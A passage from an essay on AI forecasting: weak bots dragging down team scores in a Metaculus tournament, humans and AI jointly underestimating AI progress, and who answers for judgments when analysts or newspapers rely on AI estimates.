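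Adding weaker forecasters can also make a team's forecasts worse. In the summer Metaculus tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, compared with −0.26 for the team of ten, probably because many of the bots were poor forecasters, though shared errors may have contributed.

People and machines can also be wrong together. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. A single miss is weak evidence, but repeated misses in the same direction suggest a common cause, and the agreement between people and machines on 5% would have given an official no warning of it.

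### Who answers for the judgment

An analyst has to be able to defend a paper she signs. If she used the AI as an assistant, she can, because she did the reasoning. If she used it as a calculator, she can defend the inputs she chose herself. If she used it as a forecaster and copied its 20% estimate, she can only cite the system's track record, and she can't tell a minister what would change her mind.

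Newspapers have even less room to delegate the judgment. If a forecaster with an excellent record put the chance that a mayor took a bribe at 95%, an editor couldn't print the accusation on that basis, any more than on the basis of the audit of the ministry's contracts. But a reporter could use an AI assistant to look for a payment record, then check the record and publish it without mentioning any probability.
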